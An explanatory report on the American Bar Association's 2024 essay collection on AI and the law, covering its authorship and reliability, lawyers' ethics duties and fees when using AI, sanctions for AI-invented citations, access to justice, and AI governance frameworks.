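# The American Bar Association's 2024 book "Artificial Intelligence: Legal Issues, Policy, and Practical Strategies"

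## What the book is, who wrote it and how far to rely on it

*Artificial Intelligence: Legal Issues, Policy, and Practical Strategies* is a collection of essays for lawyers who use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work or advise clients who use it. The American Bar Association (ABA) published it in 2024. Cynthia Cwik, Christopher Suarez and Lucy Thomson edited the book, and more than 40 people contributed.

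The ABA is a voluntary national association of US lawyers. Adams and Reese's *Pera Co-Authors Ethics Chapter in ABA Book on AI and Law*, a law firm's notice about one of the chapters, describes it as the largest voluntary association of lawyers in the world. The ABA accredits law schools, runs continuing education and writes model rules of professional conduct. It does not license or discipline lawyers, because state supreme courts and their agencies do that. A chapter in an ABA book is therefore non-binding advice from its authors.

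Two groups within the ABA produced the book. The Science and Technology Law Section (the SciTech Section) set up the ABA's first AI committee in 2007–08 and has held a yearly conference, the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute, since 2020. Mary Smith created the other group, the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence (the AI Task Force), when she became ABA president in August 2023, after several months of planning with Thomson. According to ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*, it began with 17 members, a 13-member advisory council and seven special advisers, and its subjects included access to justice, legal education, and AI governance and risk. A year later, the AI Task Force's *Report on the Impact of AI on the Practice of Law* (2024), usually called the Year 1 Report, put the total at 50 people. The Task Force has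 since finished its work. It released a second report in December 2025, and the ABA's Center for Innovation has taken over its role, according to ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*.

AI means computer systems that perform tasks that used to require human thought. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to a prompt, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made it famous. AI text generators predict their answers word by word, so they can produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The standard example among lawyers is a brief that two New York attorneys filed with six fictitious case citations from ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and their firm. He also wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, a passage Smith quoted in *AI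 and the Legal Landscape*.

### How the book was made

In a Law360 interview, *'AI Is Here To Stay,' Co-Editor Of New ABA Book Says*, Cwik described how the book was produced. The proposal went to the SciTech Section and ABA Publishing about a year before the book came out. Authors submitted their chapters in December 2023 or January 2024 and revised them after the editors commented, and editing ended in May 2024. Cwik found it hardest to hold busy people to tight deadlines while the subject kept changing and the authors kept wanting to update their chapters.

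The book cannot be expected to cover anything after May 2024. The ABA's first ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, came out about two months later. Some of the text may be older than May, since the first drafts date from the winter. The governance section of the Task Force's Year 1 Report, which draws on a chapter of the book, cites a December 2023 press release on the European Union's AI Act, a tracker of bills in Congress as it stood on January 5, and a government web page visited on May 23, 2024. The report's writers may have added the later references themselves, so the footnotes are only a hint about the chapter's age. They are still reason enough to check even the book's account of spring 2024.

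The editors recruited authors largely from people they already knew. Cwik told Law360 that they turned to members and special advisers of the AI Task Force, and to speakers from the Section's AI and robotics institutes. The contributors come from corporate legal departments, private practice, nonprofits, universities, government, the courts and business. This was a quick way to assemble experts, and perhaps the only way on such a schedule. As a result, the authors, editors and sponsoring bodies overlap a good deal, and Cwik mentioned no outside referees.

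The editors themselves are at the centre of that overlap. Their biographies on the bookseller's page for Barnes & Noble's *Artificial Intelligence* give the following picture:

- **Cynthia Cwik** was a litigation partner for 20 years at two global firms, Jones Day and Latham & Watkins, mostly in cases about science, technology and healthcare. She is a past chair of the SciTech Section and was a vice-chair of the AI Task Force, where she led the working groups on governance, generative AI and legal education.
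- **Christopher Suarez** trained in electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is a partner at the law firm Steptoe, litigates patent, copyright and trade secret cases, and was the Section's budget officer when the book appeared.
- **Lucy Thomson** prosecuted white-collar crime and litigated civil rights cases at the US Department of Justice, then worked as a senior engineer at the technology company CSC. She has been consumer privacy ombudsman in 35 federal bankruptcy cases and runs her own firm, Livingston PLLC. She chaired the Section in 2012–13 and the AI Task Force from its start, and co-wrote the ABA's Resolution 604 on AI.

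Thomson also co-edited an earlier ABA book on the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet) with the same subtitle, "Legal Issues, Policy, and Practical Strategies". The AI book follows an established ABA pattern of surveys for practitioners written by many contributors.

### What it covers

The publisher's description, as the distributor reproduces it in Ingram Academic's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), names nine topics:

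1. the main concepts of AI, in a primer
2. legal questions that cut across fields, among them governance and ethics
3. the management of a law practice, with digital assistants, use cases and responsible use
4. the courts, and the justice gap (the difference between the civil legal help people need and the help they get)
5. intellectual property, and the meeting of AI with the Internet of Things
6. employment law and the workplace
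7. risks to cybersecurity, privacy and national security
8. the view of practitioners in Europe
9. the long-term future of AI

That list of subjects doesn't show how many chapters each one gets. Neither the booksellers nor the Texas A&M University library's record of the ebook, Cwik, Suarez and Thomson's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), includes a table of contents. Other sources identify some individual chapters. Four law firms announced their own lawyers' contributions: Adams and Reese, McLane Middleton in *John Weaver & Andrew Sutton Contributors for American Bar Association's New AI Book*, Morgan Lewis in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Steptoe in a notice about Suarez. The Task Force cited two chapters in footnotes to its Year 1 Report, and Cwik talked about two more in the interview. In the table, quotation marks show a confirmed title; the other entries describe the subject.

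| Chapter | Authors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 5, on generative AI in the legal industry | Scott Milner, Colleen Nihill, Bansri McCarthy | Morgan Lewis |
| Legal ethics and lawyers' duties when they use AI | Lucian Pera, John Weaver, Andrew Sutton | Adams and Reese; McLane Middleton |
| "Governing AI in a Changing World" | Cynthia Cwik, Karen Silverman, Joseph Blass | ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence |
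| "Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice" | R. Brescia, James Sandman | ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence |
| "Artificial Intelligence and the Intellectual Property Explosion" | Christopher Suarez with at least one co-author | Steptoe |
| "Legal Issues at the Convergence of AI and the Internet of Things" | Christopher Suarez | Steptoe |
| Digital legal assistants | Ivan Fong, general counsel of Medtronic | Law360 |
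| Generative AI's capacity for prediction, as seen by a company's lawyers | Steven Croley, general counsel of Ford | Law360 |

That makes eight chapters and fourteen named authors, about a third of the contributors. Cwik described another chapter on how law schools are changing their courses and clinics, but did not name its author. She also mentioned two professors from outside the law, one in data science and philosophy and the other in electrical engineering and computer science. Their names do not appear in the firms' notices or on the booksellers' pages.

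Half of the fourteen held a post in the ABA or its AI work. Cwik and Sandman were vice-chairs of the Task Force, Silverman sat on its advisory council and Fong was a special adviser. Weaver was vice-chair of the steering committee for the AI and robotics institute, Suarez was an officer of the Section, and Pera sat on the ABA's Board of Governors. This supports what Cwik told Law360 about recruitment.

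The ABA sells the book for $149.95, and there appears to be no free copy of the full text online. Anyone without a copy has to rely on these same sources for what the chapters argue, and some are more reliable than others. A law firm's notice is publicity, so it is good evidence of who wrote a chapter but weak evidence of what the chapter contains. Cwik knew the whole text but was recommending it to buyers. The governance pages of the Year 1 Report come closest to the book's substance, though the footnote's phrase "based on" a chapter could mean anything from light trimming to a rewrite.

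The publisher's list of subjects does not include liability, the question of who pays when an AI system causes harm, and none of the eight chapters in the table is devoted to it. Another chapter may discuss it briefly, but checking that would require the full text. The omission is odd because the ABA's previous AI book had a chapter on product liability by Stephen Wu, who sat on the AI Task Force's advisory council in 2024. It also matters to practitioners. Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* describes responsibility for AI errors as one of the biggest challenges in the Task Force's final report, which leaves courts to decide the question case by case.

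### Dates and page counts

Sources give conflicting publication data for the book, though the dates are fairly easy to reconcile. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the release in July 2024, and Morgan Lewis dates its notice of the book July 25. Law360 reported that the book came out on a Friday, which rules out August 1, the Thursday of the official launch at the ABA's annual meeting in Chicago. So the book was probably on sale in July, and the launch was ceremonial. Ingram Academic and Barnes & Noble give September 3, which looks like the date for the general book trade, and the Australian bookshop Abbey's lists Cwik, Suarez and Thomson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) under December 11. These later dates do not imply a later version of the text.

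Sources disagree on the book's length. Law360 reported 287 pages, while Ingram Academic and Barnes & Noble both list 358. The other 71 pages might be front matter, biographies and an index, or the reporter may have taken the figure from an earlier proof, but nobody has explained the difference. The higher figure is safer for the book on sale, although the two sellers' agreement proves little because sellers usually copy such data from the publisher. The Texas A&M record lists the ebook as unpaged, so it makes sense to cite the book by chapter and author.

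### What the praise is worth

The German bookseller Schweitzer Online prints five endorsements of the book under a heading that means "reviews and voices", but none is a review. Seth Waxman, a former US Solicitor General who was a special adviser to the AI Task Force, called the book "thoughtful" and "well-written". Michael Fricklas, chief legal officer of Advance Publications, who was a member of the Task Force, expected it to become a key resource for lawyers. Two other endorsers, Judy Perry Martinez and William Hubbard, are past presidents of the ABA. Waxman's lines also appear, slightly altered, in the Task Force's Year 1 Report, where the same sentence commends the Task Force's work. The two versions should count as one opinion.

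The exception is David Kappos, a former director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, who does not appear in the Task Force's lists of members and advisers. His blurb is the most specific of the five. He wrote that the book runs from basic definitions to advanced practice, that several pieces show why lawyers need to understand AI technically, and that responsible governance, or "good AI hygiene" in one author's words, is a theme throughout. This is a useful description, but publishers print only favourable blurbs.

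The book appears to have no independent reviews. Criminal Law Library Blog reported in April 2025 that formal reviews "remain limited" and cited only endorsements and a single two-star Goodreads rating. That rating is anonymous and unexplained, so it is no more informative than the endorsements.

The authors' backgrounds are a better guide to how far to rely on the book. Pera served on the commission that rewrote the ABA's model conduct rules, and Sandman is president emeritus of the Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States. A lawyer would want to hear from Pera on ethics and from Sandman on access to justice. Several authors also have a stake in the subject. Weaver, for example, chairs his firm's AI practice group, and Suarez advises clients on AI policies. Such interests are normal in a practitioners' handbook and are no reason to distrust a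 statement of law, but they are worth remembering where a chapter recommends that companies take expert advice.

### How it compares with other books

Adams and Reese wrongly called this the ABA's first book on AI and the law. The ABA's Business Law Section had already published Claypoole, Agin and colleagues' *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines* (2019). That book has 29 chapters and runs to 756 pages according to the publisher's page (American Bar Association, 2019), more than twice the length of the 2024 book. It covers self-driving vehicles (in a chapter of some 120 pages), aviation, military uses, healthcare regulation, and the law of Canada and Australia, none of which appear in the 2024 book's list of topics. Its part on AI and lawyers takes up only about 36 pages. Because the 2019 book predates ChatGPT by three years, the 2024 book replaces it on lawyers' own use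 of generative AI. The older book may still be the fuller of the two on product liability and physical machines, though it is dated.

Two newer books may be more current. Garon's *Artificial Intelligence Law and Regulation in a Nutshell* (2025) covers intellectual property, products liability, defamation, and state privacy and biometric laws. Jon Garon also wrote the labor law chapter in the 2019 volume. Munsterman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law in a Nutshell* (2026) is closer to the ABA book's practical side. It covers Formal Opinion 512, sanctions for invented citations, judges' orders on disclosing AI use, deepfake evidence and liability when AI systems fail, and it includes prompts and vendor checklists. These summaries come from the books' publisher and call for the same caution as the ABA's. But on dates alone, a lawyer who wants one current book on using AI in practice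 should start with Munsterman, and one with a question about liability should consult either book before the ABA volume.

The ABA has since published two introductions to AI. *A Lawyer's Guide to AI*, released in early 2026, explains ten essential concepts (Legal News, *ABA releases 'A Lawyer's Guide to AI'*). Its author, Henshon, is the long-time chair of the ABA's committee on AI and robotics. The 194-page *Think Like a Lawyer about Artificial Intelligence* followed in May 2026. The 2024 collection is still the ABA's fullest survey of AI by specialists in many fields since ChatGPT appeared.

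## Using AI in a law practice

### Choosing the tasks

Chapter 5 of the book, by Scott Milner, Colleen Nihill and Bansri McCarthy, names four kinds of routine task that lawyers might give to AI: summarizing, analysis, classification and drafting. According to their firm, Morgan Lewis, the three expect generative AI to make this work more efficient. They also warn that the output can be wrong or invented and needs diligent checking.

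Some of these tasks are easier to check than others. A lawyer can compare a summary of a witness's testimony with the transcript, and can test a classification of 10,000 emails by reading a sample. A draft brief relies on legal authorities outside the case file, so someone has to look up each one.

The ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence favoured work that is easier to check in its Year 1 Report. It described "extractive AI", which answers only from documents the lawyer has chosen, as the most common kind of AI in law firms and legal departments in 2024. A company's lawyer could ask such a tool to list every purchasing contract that departs from the company's standard limit on liability, with the riskiest first. The tool may still misread a contract, but the lawyer can check its answer against the contract itself.

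Ivan Fong's chapter discusses digital legal assistants, which Cwik described to Law360 as tools trained on legal data that respond to ordinary language, condense large amounts of information and draft documents. In a statement for the Year 1 Report, Fong predicted that these assistants will reduce how much of this work legal professionals do. He also asked courts and bar associations to speed up guidance and testing protocols, because immature assistants can harm lawyers and the public.

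According to Cwik's summary of his chapter, Steven Croley argues that generative AI can estimate the probability of a claim or lawsuit at a level beyond human ability, using variables such as location, demographics, and product and marketing conditions. Lawyers should be slower to rely on these estimates than on an AI-written summary, because they can't check a probability against a source document. The only real test is to compare many predictions with what happened: about 30% of the products that a system rates at a 30% risk of a lawsuit should end up in one. A company with thousands of past claims can do this, but a small firm usually has too few.

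As general counsel, Fong and Croley buy legal services as well as provide them. Their interest in these tools supports Cwik's warning that clients will expect their lawyers to use AI and charge less as a result.

### The duties that apply

States adapt the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct into binding rules for lawyers. John Weaver, Andrew Sutton and Lucian Pera wrote the book's chapter on lawyers' duties under the Model Rules, but the notice from McLane Middleton gives no details of their argument. The chapter predates Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued on July 29, 2024, so the opinion is a better starting point for lawyers, with the chapter as background.

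The law firm Katten's summary of the opinion, *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, notes that ABA formal opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars and courts may take a different view. By August 2024, the Task Force had already listed guidance from seven states and the District of Columbia.

Neither the committee nor the Task Force thought that AI needed new ethics rules. They applied the old ones, as follows.

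Competence under Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, including whether it looks up real cases or composes an answer from patterns in its training data. It does not require learning to program. The committee tied the amount of checking to the tool and the task, so a list of ideas for cross-examination needs less checking than a brief.

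**Confidentiality (Rule 1.6).** Many AI providers keep what users type and train later models on it, which could expose a client's secrets to other users. Before entering client information, a lawyer has to find out how the provider uses, shares and stores it. Formal Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters it into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a stock sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Some firms avoid the problem by contracting for tools that do not train on their prompts.

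Clients can also give away their own secrets by talking to chatbots. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that these conversations are not covered by privilege, which keeps talks between lawyer and client out of evidence. One trial court's ruling does not bind others, but a prudent lawyer would now warn new clients not to discuss their case with a chatbot.

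**Communication (Rule 1.4).** The Task Force took the broad view that lawyers must explain to clients what technology they use on a matter. The ethics committee made disclosure depend on the facts. A lawyer must answer honestly if asked, and must raise the subject if AI output will influence a significant decision in the case or if using AI affects the fee. Telling the client at the outset satisfies both views and takes little effort.

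**Supervision (Rules 5.1 and 5.3).** Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI use, and a supervising lawyer is responsible for what associates and paralegals produce with it. The duty also applies to a lawyer who only signs a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two.

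Rule 3.3, on candor to the court, requires lawyers to confirm that every authority they cite exists and supports the point, and to correct false statements they have already made. The Task Force extended this duty to evidence. If a client may have used AI to fake a recording, the lawyer has to question its authenticity before offering it to a court or using it in settlement talks. Dismissing a genuine recording as a fake is equally improper.

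### Fees: a worked example

Rule 1.5 requires fees to be reasonable, and AI makes that harder to judge because a lawyer's hours no longer reflect the value of the work. Suppose a brief used to take 10 hours at $400 an hour, but with AI it takes 3, including checking. The hourly bill would fall from $4,000 to $1,200 for the same brief.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Lawyer earns per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
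| By the hour, without AI | $4,000 | $400 |
| By the hour, with AI | $1,200 | $400 |
| Flat fee of $4,000, with AI | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Flat fee of $2,000, with AI | $2,000 | $667 |

Under an hourly agreement, the lawyer may bill for the 3 hours worked but not the 7 hours saved, however good the brief is. If checking takes longer than expected, the lawyer may bill that time too. Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer may not bill for time spent learning to use AI in general. An ordinary subscription normally counts as overhead, but a lawyer can pass on a per-use charge for a particular matter if the client has agreed to it.

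A flat fee is a price that the lawyer and client agree on for the whole job, so the lawyer can keep some of the saving. But the committee warned that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee as before when AI makes the work much faster, which puts the $4,000 fee in doubt. It gave no formula for reducing the fee. A fee of $2,000, quoted with the use of AI in mind, would halve the client's bill and still reward the lawyer for working efficiently.

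Under the hourly rule, a firm that buys a good tool and checks its output properly loses $2,800 on every such brief. This loss explains why the Task Force expected productive use of AI to bring more flat fees and retainers.

### Invented citations

The best count of AI hallucinations in court comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. In November, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases worldwide.

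The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as more decisions are found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total in late December 2025 as 712, so Charlotin has evidently found more than 200 older decisions since then.

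Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. That is fair relative to the volume of litigation, but the database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also points out that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

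Most of the people caught have no lawyer, but the number of lawyers caught has risen steeply. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on October 12 and found 587 US entries involving a lawyer, with 18 from 2023 and 2024 combined, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries and a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was $110,204. These payments include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

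A lawyer's conduct after an error is discovered affects the penalty. In *Couvrette*, the court found that deleting the fake cases while leaving their statements of law in place was a coverup. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each in June and suspended them from practice before it for six months. It told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and disclose its source.

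Later cases show how far the consequences can reach:

- In August a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, and the sanctions included a referral to the state bar (Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).
- In September a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
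- In October a New York federal judge who had already ended a case as a sanction ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the AI use (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

### Error rates of legal research tools

Buying a product made for lawyers reduces the risk but does not remove it. Only 117 of the 587 entries that Vaquill examined name a tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or one of its underlying models, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In one of the latter, *United States v. Farris*, counsel admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. These counts do not show which tools are safer, because they don't account for how many lawyers use each one.

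The figure lawyers quote most often is that legal research tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, gave it in the Year 1 Report, from a study Ho had worked on. The result dates from 2024, although the study appeared in a journal in 2025 and UNC Law Library was still citing the range in the present tense in June 2026. The range therefore does not describe today's products. It did not describe typical legal work even in 2024, because the test used deliberately challenging questions, such as those from bar exams and appeals. It is still good evidence that connecting a model to a legal database does not stop it from making things up.

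Newer tests look for errors that are harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cited cases were real, so a search for fake citations would not have caught these errors.

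Each kind of error needs its own check. A free lookup tool on the website CourtListener shows whether a case exists, but only reading the case shows whether it supports the point. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether the case is still good law. The only safeguard Hicks names against a needless concession is a lawyer who knows the client and the case, which is a reason to be careful about cutting the 3 hours in the billing example any further.

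### Courts and law schools

Many judges have issued their own rules on AI. The Task Force counted dozens of standing orders in 2024 and criticized them as inconsistent and often vague. It feared that they would discourage lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI at all. The rules still vary. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt it. Lawyers therefore need to check the court's rules, and often the individual judge's, before they file.

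The Year 1 Report sets out a proposal by Paul Grimm, a retired judge, and Professor Maura Grossman to change the federal rule on authenticating evidence to address AI-generated material and deepfakes. If both sides agree that an item came from an AI system, the party offering it would have to show that the software produced valid and reliable results in that instance. If one side alleges a deepfake, it would first have to prove that the item is more likely than not fabricated or altered. The other side could then use the item only if it showed that the item's value as proof outweighs its likely prejudicial effect. In 2024 the committee responsible for the rules preferred to wait and see.

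Courts are also receiving more AI-written filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings with known hallucinations. This was necessary because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The one-third figure is a careful estimate, but judges should not treat a detector's result on a single filing as proof.

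Cwik told Law360 that the book's chapter on legal education discusses how generative AI could let law school clinics, where students work on real cases, handle more of them. According to survey figures in the Year 1 Report, 55% of responding schools offered classes dedicated to AI, and 85% were considering changes to their curricula. Only 29 deans and faculty members responded, and those already interested in AI were probably the most likely to reply. The survey shows that some schools had begun to adapt by 2024, but it is weak evidence about the rest.

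Law schools have since taken different approaches to AI. Hicks reports that Berkeley Law now bars it for most coursework. In a 2026 survey, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A ban may protect students' learning of basic skills, but it leaves firms to teach them how to check AI output, so a supervising lawyer should not assume that a new recruit knows how.

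### The justice gap

The book's chapter by R. Brescia and James Sandman is subtitled "A Potential Game Changer in Closing the Justice Gap". The Task Force cited it as an excellent source of examples of AI in use. The access to justice section of the Year 1 Report explains at greater length how AI could help close that gap. Sandman chaired the working group on access to justice, so the report's reasoning may be close to the chapter's, but the Task Force did not present it as a summary of the chapter.

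Both sides have lawyers in only 24% of civil cases in state courts, and tens of millions of Americans deal with the legal system without a lawyer every year. Given this need, the Task Force argued that AI could help legal aid lawyers serve more people and give reliable information directly to those who have no lawyer. To that end, it wanted training for legal aid groups, published examples of real use, standards for judging the quality of AI answers, and affordable access to the best tools.

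A figure often cited with this argument needs correcting. In the Law360 interview, Cwik said that 92% of Americans get insufficient help with their civil justice problems, and attributed the figure to authors in the book. The Year 1 Report correctly states that 92% of the substantial civil legal problems of *low-income* Americans receive no help or inadequate help. The figure counts problems, not people. Robert notes in *Bridging the Gap* that it comes from a 2022 Legal Services Corporation study. The error may be Cwik's or the book's, so it is safer for lawyers to quote the Corporation directly.

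Critics doubt that AI will help the people who need it most. Simshaw's *Access to A.I. Justice* describes the fear of a two-tier system, in which poor people get inferior automated help or only expensive firms can make good use of the technology. Cost makes this fear plausible. *How to Harness AI for Justice* (2024), by a law professor, a law librarian and a judge, warns that the more accurate models may be too expensive for access-to-justice work. It adds that a person who gets wrong advice on how to respond to a lawsuit may lose by default. The Task Force also acknowledged that subscription prices could widen the gap.

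Rashida Richardson, a law professor, argues in Northeastern University School of Law's *Artificial Intelligence Poised To Hinder, Not Help, Access to Justice* that the problem is deeper structural inequities, not access to technology. Richardson is right about the causes. A tenant who owes rent and has no money needs more than a well-drafted answer. But the answer can still help, since a tenant with a good defence can lose the case by failing to raise it.

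The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is stronger on the risks than on the benefits. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's database as of October 2026, so many are clearly using AI and some are getting into trouble with it. As evidence of benefits, the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Can AI help close the access-to-justice gap?* cites a 2026 survey in which 79% of legal professionals said that technology had improved access to justice over the past decade. But that is the opinion of people who provide legal services, and it covers all technology, most of it older than ChatGPT. A better test would compare the court outcomes of tenants or debtors who use AI tools with those of similar people who don't.

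## Advising a client on AI rules and governance

A company that builds or uses AI needs to know which rules apply to it now and how to prepare for future ones. The book covers this in "Governing AI in a Changing World", by Cynthia Cwik, Karen Silverman and Joseph Blass. The closest free substitute is the governance section of the American Bar Association's *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), its Task Force's Year 1 Report. LawNext's *AI Has Moved From Experiment to Infrastructure for the Legal Profession* (2025) shows that the Task Force's second report has the same main title, so lawyers should cite the two by year.

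That section is a fair guide to the chapter's approach but not to its wording, because it may include updates that are not in the chapter. It covers a Colorado law passed in May 2024, just as editing of the book ended. It also describes the European Union's AI Act as passed, although the press release it cites announced only a deal between negotiators.

### From binding law to principles

The section covers laws first, then voluntary standards, then principles meant to prepare a company for future rules. This order also works as a procedure, though the Task Force did not present it as one. For example, a lawyer could follow it when advising a company that manages apartments in Denver and buys software to score rental applicants.

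The landlord's lawyer would begin with the laws that already bind the landlord, most of which do not mention AI. The Task Force cited a 2023 statement in which four federal agencies said their existing powers cover automated systems. The federal statutes on fair housing and credit reporting therefore come first, followed by Colorado's AI law. Foreign law may apply too. According to USLAW's *The European Union's AI Act Makes Its Mark*, the EU act covers American companies that sell AI products in the EU or whose services produce output affecting people there. The act probably does not cover the landlord, but it may cover the landlord's software vendor.

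The main voluntary standard is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency that sets technical standards. It divides risk management into four functions. The landlord would decide who is responsible for the scoring tool (govern), work out where it is used and whom it could hurt (map), test it (measure), and fix or withdraw it if the results are bad (manage).

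The Year 1 Report misdescribes part of NIST's framework when it calls safety, security, fairness and other qualities "subgoals" of validity and reliability. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, so a tool can predict unpaid rent accurately and still be unfair or insecure.

A voluntary standard can also gain legal force. Colorado's 2024 act gave companies a defence if they followed the NIST framework and found and corrected their own violations. A customer can make the framework binding by writing it into a contract.

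### What the five principles ask of a company

The Task Force found five groups of principles in most codes of responsible AI, and called them aspirational.

Human-centeredness means that AI respects people's rights, dignity and autonomy. The landlord should ask whether it needs a score at all, and should let a rejected applicant reach a person.

Accountability means that humans are explicitly responsible for what the system does. Someone at the company needs the authority to overrule the score or switch the tool off. The vendor contract should also settle who pays for mistakes, and the Task Force's pages on insurance recommend indemnity and insurance clauses for this. These clauses shift the cost of a mistake, but the landlord still has duties to applicants.

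Safety and security means that the system must not harm users or leak data. The Task Force also included accuracy and robustness under this heading. A rental tool holds income records and identity documents, and it can confuse two people with the same name, so the landlord has to test for leaks and mix-ups.

Transparency and explainability require that the people who supervise an AI system, and the people it is used to evaluate, can understand how it works. The Task Force noted that transparency can concern the human process as well as the technology. A landlord that cannot see inside its vendor's model, for example, can still tell applicants what data went into their scores, how much weight staff gave the scores and who made the decisions.

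The last group, ethics and fairness, goes beyond what the law requires and includes freedom from bias. To check for bias, the company has to measure the error rate for each demographic group separately, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. The background report to the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023) cites research on commercial facial analysis programs, which made errors on 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. In a test group of 90 light-skinned men and 10 dark-skinned women, the overall error rate would be only about 4%.

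### Resolution 604

The ABA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, adopted Resolution 604 on February 6, 2023. Lucy Thomson, who co-wrote it, introduced it to the House. Unlike the Year 1 Report, which gives only its authors' opinions, the resolution is ABA policy. It has three guidelines:

1. Developers should keep their AI systems under human authority, oversight and control.
2. People and organizations should be accountable for the consequences of their use of AI, unless they took reasonable measures to mitigate the harm.
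3. Developers should make their systems transparent and traceable by documenting key decisions about data, procedures and outcomes, while protecting intellectual property.

The resolution defines "developers" to include integrators, suppliers and operators. The landlord is therefore a developer even though it wrote no software. It cannot document how the vendor chose its training data, so it needs a contractual right to the vendor's records.

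The exception in the second guideline matters most to a client. Thomson argued that people and companies should not be able to pass their legal responsibility to a machine, according to ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023). But the guideline excuses a company that took reasonable measures, even if someone was harmed. That resembles negligence law, where liability depends on whether the defendant was careful enough, and is more lenient than strict liability, under which even a careful defendant can owe damages. A client should not treat the exception as a defence in court, since the resolution has no legal force and a statute may set a stricter test.

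The resolution is also incomplete as a governance code. Its background report mentions discrimination, but a footnote leaves algorithmic bias, privacy and intellectual property to possible later resolutions. In *American Bar Association Adopts New AI Accountability Resolution* (2023), the privacy group EPIC attached most importance to the ABA's call for Congress, federal agencies and the states to follow the guidelines in their own rules.

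### The law in 2024 and in late 2026

The legal part of the 2024 section is badly out of date. Colorado's AI Act, its leading state example, never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act was repealed and replaced on May 14, 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the replacement, SB 26-189, narrower but still significant for the systems it covers.

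| Subject | Year 1 Report, August 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The main federal policy on safe and trustworthy AI, with most tasks assigned to the Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on measuring and managing risk | Still voluntary. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A White House plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
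| US AI Safety Institute | A NIST body that studies AI risks | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
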